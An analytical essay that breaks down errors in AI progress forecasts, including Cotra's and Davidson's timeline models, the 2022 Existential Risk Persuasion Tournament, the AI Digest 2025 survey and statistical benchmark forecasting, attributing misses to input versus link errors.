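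Her error divides into two parts at that step. Going from 1.3× to 1.7× closes 0.11 of the 0.36 OOM, and going from 1.7× to 3× closes the other 0.25. About 30% of the error therefore came from her adjustment and 70% from evidence that was already too low for the purpose. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes the second part to the measured speed of algorithmic progress differing by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

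Cotra acknowledged the weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component and that many readers would want to change her assumptions. The critic Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, though only as an aside to an argument about Moore's law. His remark has some value as evidence because he singled out the figure before anyone had the later data.

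Davidson's settings imply that software for training AI becomes about 1.25× as efficient each year, but the summary of his report says that its efficiency is already doubling roughly once a year. If he believed the summary's figure, about half of the 0.38 OOM error came from a mismatch between his beliefs and his model's settings, which he could have found without new data.

### Running the corrected numbers through the model

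Crox wanted to find out how far an error of 0.47 or 0.68 OOM a year would move the headline date. He started from the interactive version of Davidson's model, which reaches full automation of the economy in 2040 with its original settings, and made two changes.

Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's. He also lowered the compute requirement, using an estimate based on existing AI systems rather than brains. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and he put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. From a starting point of 2.5%, full automation would then require about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of the original 10³⁶.

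The new growth rates alone bring full automation forward to late 2034, and the new requirement alone brings it forward to 2032. Both together give late 2028. In calendar years the separate effects are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, but the combined effect is only 12. Faster growth saves less time when there is less distance to cover. Averaging over the two orders of correction, as Shapley values do, gives

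$$\text{growth: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2040-2034)+(2032-2028)\big] = 5 \text{ years},$$

$$\text{requirement: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2040-2032)+(2034-2028)\big] = 7 \text{ years}.$$

Counting in whole calendar years could make these shares wrong by up to a year. Still, the requirement accounts for more of the change than the growth rates do, and algorithms are only part of the growth rates.

With Epoch's growth rates alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander writes that it gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch's numbers, but this credits the growth rates with a result that also needed a much lower requirement. Crox's 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, and all three also include his new estimates of how much AI can already automate.

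He may nevertheless be right about Cotra, whose model has no feedback from AI to AI research. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance from the models of 2020 to her requirement as twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew at a constant rate $g$ from 2020, the date would be

$$2020 + \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}.$$

For $g = 2.5$ this gives 2050, close to her published forecast. The calculation is a crude approximation of her model, which includes limits on spending and a wide distribution for the requirement, but it shows how the same two corrections change the forecast when nothing accelerates. The table applies Crox's corrections to both.

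| | Davidson's model, run by Crox | Constant growth from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 | 2050 |
| New growth rates only | 2034 | 2031 |
| New requirement only | 2032 | 2041 |
| Both | 2028 | 2028 |
| Years due to growth (Shapley) | 5 | 16 |
| Years due to requirement (Shapley) | 7 | 6 |

If growth is constant, the growth rates account for nearly three quarters of the change. Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date from 2050 to 2035, which supports Alexander's remark that getting this one parameter right would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

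The two columns differ because growth accelerates within Davidson's model. Even with the original settings, the model covers the last four or five orders of magnitude between 2036 and 2040, at about one a year or more. His low starting rates therefore delay only the earlier growth. A mistake about today's growth has less effect on a forecast that includes later acceleration. An analyst who uses the wrong forecaster's link between inputs and forecast will blame the wrong parameter for the error.

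Crox's two corrections are not fully separate, because the run labelled "new requirement only" also partly reflects his faster rate of algorithmic progress. To express current systems' training compute in terms of 2022 algorithms, he multiplied it by 3 for each year of algorithmic progress. For Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model of 2024, this turned about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 5 × 10²⁶. Davidson's slower rate would have given a result about eight times lower, and the requirement Crox derived from it would have fallen by a similar factor.

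### The case against the compute requirement

Many critics objected to Cotra's estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs, not to the growth rates. They considered this estimate the hard part of the forecast and thought she had based it on analogies with no real connection to the question. Nematodes contribute so much to her evolution anchor that she treats the average ancestor as a nematode. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that the whole method was unsound and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

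Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out. Dropping them and keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that needs to plan over hours or days, barely changes the estimates. He leaves open whether this was good design or luck. The difference matters because a forecaster who got the right average from meaningless anchors would have no reason to trust the next average.

He also argues that differences between anchors count for little over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's numbers don't bear this out. Her requirement for an anchor based on the brain is

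$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the compute the model uses in the time it takes to process one second's worth of human experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $H$ is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, with $\alpha$ about 0.8. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. According to Epoch AI, the median requirement is about 10³² FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones. At her growth rate, those five orders of magnitude take more than 12 years to cross. At 12× a year they take less than five, so fast growth has made the question less important than it looked in 2020.

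Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a revised version of the model in 2022. His best guess for the median was 2036, against Cotra's 2052. Alexander credits him with seeing that algorithms would improve faster than she thought, with the benefit of two more years of data. But Hobbhahn's doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years amounts to only about 1.6× a year, a quarter of the way from 1.3× to 3× on a logarithmic scale. He also assumed that a transformative model could run on about 30 times less compute than Cotra had assumed. With a proportional cut in the number of parameters, her formula then lowers the requirement by

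$$30^{\,1+0.8} \approx 500 \text{ times}.$$

In the constant-growth calculation, Hobbhahn's faster algorithmic progress alone brings the forecast forward by about six years, and his smaller model alone by about seven. He also shifted weight away from the evolution and genome anchors, which brings it forward further. His lower compute requirement therefore moved his forecast toward current ones at least as much as his faster algorithmic progress did.

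He also criticized how Cotra handled uncertainty. She gave the requirement a probability distribution but entered the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values. She did publish alternative versions, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. The same post treats the 18% as her forecast, as most readers would, but that number doesn't include her uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

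This difference in treatment affects which parameter should be said to have "failed". Crox's requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP is close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and she gave a combined weight of 25% to that anchor and the lifetime anchor, which requires less compute. If Crox is right, the true value is towards the low end of Cotra's distribution, and a proper scoring rule would penalize her only modestly. Nothing in her best guess allowed for algorithms improving at a rate of 3×. So her compute requirement may have added at least as many years of error as her growth rates did and still have been the better forecast.

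Cotra's model leaves out compute used at run time. One critic of Alexander's review notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic attributes much of the recent progress to models that think for longer. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. If the critic is right, some of the forecast error comes from omitting run-time compute.

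### A headline without an outcome

Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so the "miss" in this dispute is the gap between Cotra's date and newer forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten puts mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Those forecasts are not independent of hers. Crox ran Davidson's model, Davidson extended Cotra's, and many of the people whose opinions make up the current range have read all three. Agreement with prevailing opinion is therefore weak support for Crox's 2030 date. It would also be a mistake to count Cotra and Davidson as two separate cases of forecasters underestimating algorithmic progress, since they made much the same assumption within a few years of each other.

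Cotra called 2050 her median and gave only a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, so it seems fair to judge her forecast by those numbers once there is an outcome. Some of her defenders would say that she wasn't aiming at a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. If 2050 were closer to an upper limit than a median, an earlier arrival would not count against the forecast.

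The growth rates are the only part of the forecast that people can already check, at least up to 2025 and to the extent that anyone can measure algorithmic progress. They can't yet check the requirement. Crox's replacement for it depends on his judgement that the systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research. He admits that this figure is hard to ground in data and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially. His central scenario does make predictions for earlier dates, with AI able to automate 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Checking them would require an agreed way to measure the share of research that AI can do.

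Effective compute will eventually provide another test. If it keeps growing 12-fold a year, it will be twelve orders of magnitude above its 2020 level by about 2031. If transformative AI arrives well before then, the requirement was too high, as Crox thinks. If effective compute passes that level and transformative AI still takes until 2050, Cotra's date will have been right because the forecast underestimated both the growth and the requirement, and the two errors cancelled.

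## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike Cotra's date, some forecasts of AI progress from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can already be compared with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after a second round of debate. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

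The tournament's organizers asked forecasters to predict AI results, such as benchmark scores, and three inputs: the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of compute and the efficiency of training. The tournament is one of the few large surveys in which forecasters predicted both results and inputs. However, the organizers did not design it to trace errors, and they did not ask how the inputs would affect the results.

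### The misses on AI results

Four AI results were known by mid-2025. Three were scores on language model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given these outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its 2025 accuracy report.

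| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters expected the least. The size of their error depends on how closely they thought the four outcomes were linked, which the tournament didn't measure. A forecaster who held the superforecasters' four probabilities and thought the outcomes independent would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If they thought one success would make the others very likely, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43. The second view is more sensible because the same advances in language models led to all four results, so the four misses are little more evidence of poor forecasting than one miss would be.

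Steinhardt's forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH too, although Sarma and colleagues count the crowd on Metaculus among the best calibrated.

The cause of these misses was probably specific to AI. General caution about new technology doesn't explain them, because the same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

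On the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and even the median of all participants did not clearly beat it. Many of those questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

### The input forecasts

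*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) and its companion post, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, convert the answers into inputs for two models of transformative AI, Cotra's model and Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach. The table's last column shows the figures Epoch AI was using at the time of the comparison.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
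|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest AI experiment | $35 million by 2024 | $60 million by 2024 | About $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (OOM) | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |

The institute's summary gives outcomes for the benchmarks but none for these input questions, so one has to judge the inputs by outside estimates.

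The forecasts of training spending were the most clearly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost 40 to 50 million dollars to train by the time the tournament closed, so the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was too low when they gave it. The experts' median was about the cost of the largest training run of 2023. During the debates, the experts had lowered their spending forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs, so discussion seems to have made the expert forecast worse.

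The long-range forecasts were even further below what followed. The superforecasters' medians imply that the cost of the largest experiment doubles every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. By Epoch AI's estimates, one OpenAI run would already have cost about $400 million.

The growth ranges in the table are somewhat too narrow. They join the group's low forecast for one year to its low forecast for a later year, and likewise for the high forecasts, which leaves out cases such as a low level in 2024 followed by rapid growth. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster is twice as unsure about growth from 2024 to 2050 as about the level in 2024, and that the two are independent. Joining percentiles then gives a range only 62% as wide as the forecaster's real one. Correcting for this would widen the superforecasters' range for spending to roughly 5 to 12.5%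 a year, still far below Epoch AI's.

The forecast for the price of compute is harder to judge, because the verdict depends as much on the assumptions used to compare prices as on the forecast. The superforecasters' median corresponds to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024. Hadshar found in 2023 that the price was already below their 90% interval for 2024. But according to Epoch AI, the Direct Approach model assumes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023, and by that figure the forecast looks about right. The tournament asked for the retail price of a billion operations per second. Converting that into FLOP per dollar requires assumptions about how long a chip lasts and how heavily its owner uses it, and large companies also pay less than the retail price.

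On algorithmic progress, the tournament asked forecasters by what factor training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet. The reference table still gave Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 from May 2019. One team checked the web page where OpenAI invited new entries and found no submissions. A question that relies on such a source may never get a proper answer, because progress can continue without anyone measuring it.

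One team extended the old rate and got factors of 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030, a gain of about 0.23 OOM a year. The superforecasters' medians imply a little less, 0.19 OOM a year. An analysis from December 2022, after the tournament had closed, put past progress in computer vision at about 0.4 OOM a year. If that rate continued, the superforecasters expected about half the actual progress, and even the team's forecast was too low because the trend it extended was out of date.

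Together, the superforecasters' doubling and halving times give a yearly growth in effective compute of

$$2^{\,1/8.4 \,+\, 1/4.1 \,+\, 1/1.6} \approx 2.0.$$

The first term is spending, the second is the price of compute and the third is algorithms. The first two together give growth in training compute, which contributes a factor of about 1.3, while algorithms contribute about 1.5. Crox estimated that actual growth was 12-fold a year, roughly 4-fold from training compute and 3-fold from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, training compute then accounts for a little over 60% of the gap, whereas algorithms accounted for the larger part with Davidson's settings. The ranking would reverse if algorithms really improved more than about 4.8-fold a year, which some published estimates allow. The comparison is also between long-run forecasts and a few years of fast growth. This difference matters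 less because the question asked for the largest experiment by each date, so a median of $300 million by 2050 is inconsistent with even a temporary boom in the 2020s.

### How the teams connected the inputs

Each team summarized its arguments, and the passages Hadshar quotes show what participants thought the inputs depended on. One team argued that a lack of text would lead developers to build smaller models and use less compute. Research at DeepMind had suggested that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data to train on efficiently. The team concluded that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

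This belief about how one input limits another could explain part of the error in spending. But the passages don't show how much text the team expected developers to find. Training datasets have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the team may have underestimated the supply of data. It may instead have overestimated how much a shortage would discourage spending, which wouldn't be an error about data.

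Several teams also expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to reduce spending, since a developer could get the same model for less money. On this view the inputs are substitutes, but in practice developers used the savings to build more capable models, and spending and efficiency rose together. Another team linked the inputs in the opposite direction, arguing that a shortage of compute would push researchers to find more efficient methods.

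Other arguments concerned the starting point. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around 10 million dollars for several years. Another noted that for an earlier trend to hold, an experiment in 2021 would have had to cost at least 200 million dollars, while GPT-3 had cost only 4.6 million. The old trend had clearly failed, but that didn't mean costs would stay flat, and they grew, but more slowly than the old trend. Some participants used such old data on the price of compute that they unknowingly forecast future prices above what compute already cost at the time. Better information about 2022 would have corrected that mistake without any improvement in forecasting.

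These results suggest that input errors contributed to the misses on benchmarks. The forecasts of spending were too low, and those of efficiency probably were too, which would lower a forecast of benchmark scores. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for both spending and benchmarks. But the benchmark figures come from domain experts, while the input figures come from all kinds of experts, because only five to seven AI specialists answered the input questions. Nobody recorded what MATH score any participant would have expected from a $150 million training run, so a superforecaster who knew the true cost in advance might have raised the forecast to the actual score or left it unchanged.

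### Transformative AI by 2070

The largest discrepancy is in the long-range forecasts. The institute and Hadshar put the participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach model and kept Epoch AI's other settings, including the compute requirement. They then compared the results with the participants' answers to a survey at the end of the tournament.

| Probability | Superforecasters | Experts |
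|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2070, from the model | 53% | 65% |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070, as stated | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, as stated | 3.75% | 16% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year by 2100, as stated | 3% | 10% |

For both groups, the model's figure for transformative AI is about 49 percentage points higher than the one participants stated. This gap alone doesn't make the participants incoherent, because the link comes from Epoch AI, not from them.

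Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as a scenario in which world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The model's definition requires only that a developer can afford to train such AI. A participant might expect such a system to exist in 2065 and still doubt that such growth would follow within five years. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change, is closer to what the model predicts. Using the survey answers for that definition closes about 9 of the 49 points for each group. In log odds, which give more weight to differences between small probabilities, it closes 40% of the gap for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

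Participants may also have rejected the model. The institute thought they probably would have, judging by their comments during the tournament. Suppose a superforecaster gives the model a 7% chance of being right and sees no other way to get transformative AI by 2070. Their overall probability is then

$$0.07 \times 53\% \approx 3.7\%,$$

which matches the stated figure without any incoherence. For the experts the same calculation requires a 25% chance that the model is right. Such doubts are not strange, since the choice of model makes a large difference by itself. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070, 18 points less than Epoch AI's, although part of that difference arises because only Cotra's version used their forecasts of compute prices.

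The questions were imperfect substitutes for the models' inputs, but this seems to matter less. If Cotra was right that narrow tasks such as ImageNet improve faster than general AI, the models' results are too high. Hadshar tested this by multiplying the time algorithms take to halve the compute requirement by 1.7, and Cotra's model gave similar results. The forecasts also assumed retail prices for compute, which lowers the models' results because large companies pay less.

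Combining medians from different people can also create a gap. Suppose three people forecast growth up to some date. The first expects 4 orders of magnitude from compute and 1 from algorithms, the second expects 1 and 4, and the third expects 4 and 4. The median for each input is 4, so the medians imply 8 orders of magnitude, but the median forecaster expects only 5. Some participants saw spending and efficiency as substitutes, so the group may well have included people like the first two. But even the most conservative set of superforecaster inputs gives about 7% by 2050 in Cotra's model, more than the 3.75% that superforecasters stated for 2070. Excluding participants who skipped the final survey also makes little difference, with the Direct Approach figures then at about 54% and 64%.

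Some answers were incoherent. The survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15%, so its probability by 2070 cannot exceed the probability of such growth by 2100. Yet superforecasters gave medians of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070 and 3% for growth above 15% by 2100, and experts gave 16% and 10%. If the same people answered both questions, at least one person in each group must have given the earlier date a higher probability than the later one, because otherwise the medians would be in the right order. During the tournament, the experts who later took the survey had given a median of 16.9% for growth above 15% by 2100. Their lower figure in the survey may therefore reflect hasty answers to a question that carried no prize.

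Participants also gave different answers about artificial general intelligence when the question format changed. About 36% of experts considered it at least 50% likely by 2070, but 61% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

These contradictions amount to only a few percentage points in the probabilities of transformative AI, so they don't show that incoherence explains a 49-point gap. The best-supported explanation for most of the gap is that participants didn't believe having enough compute would lead to transformative AI by 2070, at least as the survey defined it. But they could have given the same answers if they had no view on how compute leads to transformative AI and chose a low number because the event sounded extreme. Only in the first case would they hold a belief about compute that later events could prove wrong.

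### The questions that would have settled it

The tournament needed a few conditional questions about the benchmarks, such as "What will the best MATH score be at the end of 2024 if the largest AI experiment by then costs 30, 150 or 700 million dollars?" If superforecasters had given the actual score a high probability at the true cost, their miss would have been mainly input error. If their answers had hardly varied with cost, better forecasts of spending would not have helped them. Asking about three levels of spending for each of the four AI results would have added 12 questions to the tournament's 172, by the institute's count. A similar set for algorithmic progress would have added 12 more.

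The question about 2070 needed two links. The first is the probability that some developer builds AI able to replace human labour, given that effective compute reaches a stated level by 2060. The second is the probability that such AI would lead to growth above 15% by 2070. The stated medians allow a rough estimate of the second. If growth that fast requires such AI, and if we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, the probability is 3.75/13, or about 29%, for superforecasters and 16/25, or 64%, for experts. The two groups may therefore disagree about what AI would do to the economy as well as about whether anyone will build it.

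Researchers could run the models separately on each superforecaster's inputs without asking any new questions, because 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each input question and many of them also took the final survey. This would remove the problem with medians. It would also show whether the people who expected more compute gave transformative AI a higher probability. If they did, that would be some evidence that they linked compute to transformative AI at all.

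The Forecasting Research Institute's later collaboration between concerned experts and sceptics came closer to asking about links. But the questions they found measure how much a piece of news would change someone's mind about existential catastrophe, not what benchmark score that person would expect from a given amount of compute.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including the ones on spending and ImageNet for that year. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The organisers could still ask the original participants for their links before 2030. But after four years of news about AI, the answers would describe what participants believe in 2026 and couldn't show why someone gave 1% in 2022.

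## One-year forecasts and tests on past data

Nobody could check the tournament's forecasts of AI results for at least two years, whereas a forecast of next December's benchmark scores resolves within about a year. One year's outcomes provide few independent tests, but short forecasts expose mistaken beliefs about the current state of AI that long forecasts tend to hide.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of this kind from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could answer as many of the questions as they liked. Epoch AI, which later analysed the results, says most had heard of the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the tournament's participants.

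| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

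On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a system starts with and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 24% on the benchmark, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, but such a large difference suggests that many forecasters reason from the latest score. The later group's starting point was also slightly inflated, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was closer to 19%.

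Cybench, the worst benchmark miss, had the opposite problem. The survey gave 35% as the best score so far, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, which Binksmith and colleagues didn't know at the time. If respondents added an expected gain to the figure they saw, the outdated figure accounts for 10 of the 20 points by which their forecasts were too low. After reading a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI instead attributes the miss to some respondents not extrapolating the trend and many expecting companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. To the extent that respondents ignored the trend, a better starting figure would have helped them less.

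SWE-bench Verified is a milder case. The 71.7% that respondents saw after o3's announcement came from the best of five attempts, but the question counted only single attempts. The best valid score was about 62%, so anyone who started from 71.7% was roughly 10 points too high, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI mentions other reasons for the high forecasts, such as companies tuning their models for this benchmark.

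Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that the respondents were right about human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate forecasts would "naively" suggest AI is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. That inference depends on how benchmark scores relate to human-level AI, which the survey had no question about. People who expected such AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than the rest. As Epoch AI points out, someone can also expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. That person could agree on every benchmark score with someone who expects it much sooner.

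### The revenue miss

The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 16 billion dollars and the outcome was 30.4 billion. Respondents' 80% intervals were also too narrow, since only 58% of the 111 intervals contained the outcome, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

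The survey supplied recent figures that add up to 4.7 billion dollars. OpenAI's part, 3.6 billion, dated from August 2024. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about 6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a growth factor, the median implies growth of 16/4.7, or about 3.4 times, while actual growth was 30.4/6.4, or about 4.8 times. In logarithms the miss splits into

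$$\underbrace{\log_{10}\frac{30.4}{16}}_{0.279} = \underbrace{\log_{10}\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{\text{baseline: } 0.134} + \underbrace{\log_{10}\frac{4.75}{3.40}}_{\text{growth: } 0.145}.$$

The stale baseline explains about 48% of the miss and growth about 52%. The baseline's share depends on the hindsight figure used for OpenAI at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* gives 5 billion instead of 5.5 billion, which would reduce the share to about 35%.

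Epoch AI also considers the baseline but concludes that growth was the main problem. Many of the written explanations assumed that growth of two to three times a year would continue. Tripling the corrected baseline gives 19.2 billion, which leaves 72% of the miss unexplained. This result differs from the calculation above because it uses a growth rate of 3 times, rather than the 3.4 times that 16 billion implies on the baseline shown. But only 33 respondents explained their revenue forecasts, and they may not resemble the median forecaster.

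The two readings are consistent if the forecaster noticed that OpenAI's figure was from August and allowed 16 months of growth instead of 12. Revenue would then need to grow by a factor of only about 2.6 a year to reach 16 billion, which is within the range that Epoch AI found in the explanations. At that rate, the forecaster would have expected about 6.1 billion at the end of 2024. The stale baseline would then have contributed little to the miss, with growth accounting for about 92% of it.

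Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. If revenue grew steadily from 6.4 to 30.4 billion, the total for the year was about 15.4 billion, which is close to the forecast of 16 billion. Epoch AI doubts that many people made this mistake, because the survey gave annualised figures. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell.

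The survey gave respondents one very good input, OpenAI's projection that it would earn 11.6 billion dollars in 2025. If revenue grew steadily from the August figure and reached that total for the year, annualised revenue would be about 21 billion by December, and OpenAI did reach about 20 billion. The projection therefore implied more revenue for OpenAI alone than the median forecast for all three companies. Respondents may have distrusted a company's forecast of its own sales, or they may not have worked out what the yearly total implied for December.

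Also asking forecasters what revenue is now and by what factor it will grow in the next twelve months would have separated these explanations. The question about current revenue matters most for short forecasts. If forecasters made the same error about growth every year for five years, it would add up to 0.72 orders of magnitude, while their error about current revenue would stay at 0.13, only about 16% of the miss.

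### Predicting scores through an intermediate measure

A statistical model can be rerun on old data, which gives many more tests than waiting for survey forecasts to resolve. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. Each started from either an AI model's training compute or its release date, and predicted the score directly or by first predicting a general measure of capability.

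They tried two such measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. With $x$ as the date or the logarithm of compute, $z$ as the capability measure and $y$ as the score, the two steps are

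$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants estimated from data.

The data covered 38 language models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or none with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

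| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step improved the forecast in three cases out of four, but made it much worse when it went from compute to Elo. The extra step can help partly because the second step can be fitted to every model, while the first can be fitted only to the few at the frontier. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

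These errors come from link error or chance, not input error, because the release date is known and the tests used each model's actual compute. Someone forecasting 2028 from compute would also have to forecast the compute, so their errors would be larger than those in the table. Release date probably did better than compute in the two-step methods because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

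Splitting the link into two steps also lets forecasters test the second step by itself, using models' actual capability. Pimpale and colleagues found typical errors of 6.8 points when predicting scores from actual PC-1 and 8.0 from actual Elo. The second step therefore worked reasonably well from Elo, which suggests that the error of 19.7 in the table came mostly from the step from compute to Elo. The comparison is rough because the test of the second step covered all models, not just those at the frontier. A straight line fitted the relationship between compute and Elo closely on the full data, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91, but it still forecast badly.

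A survey allows this kind of check only if it also includes a question about the intermediate measure. It records what a forecaster expects at a few values of an input, whereas a fitted curve gives a prediction for any value and can be tested on past data repeatedly. But the curve doesn't show why a person's forecast was wrong, because it isn't what that person believed.

Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026 by using release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict the scores. The AI Digest survey collected forecasts for the same benchmarks for the end of 2025.

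| Benchmark | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two statistical forecasts assume that someone gets the best out of each model with well-designed tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, but 62% with the best public software. They had no results with better software for RE-Bench and warned that their forecast for it might be too low. They also warned that the method ignored gains from letting models think longer. That missing input is a plausible cause of the RE-Bench miss.

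On Cybench, the formula's forecast was 16 points too low and the survey's was 20 points too low. The formula extrapolated the trend and included no assumption about companies hiding their hacking scores, so extrapolation, at least with this formula, would have reduced the survey's error by only 4 points. An analyst could find out which step of the formula failed by putting the leading model's actual Elo rating into the second step. The new ratings would first have to be converted to the old scale, because Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool.

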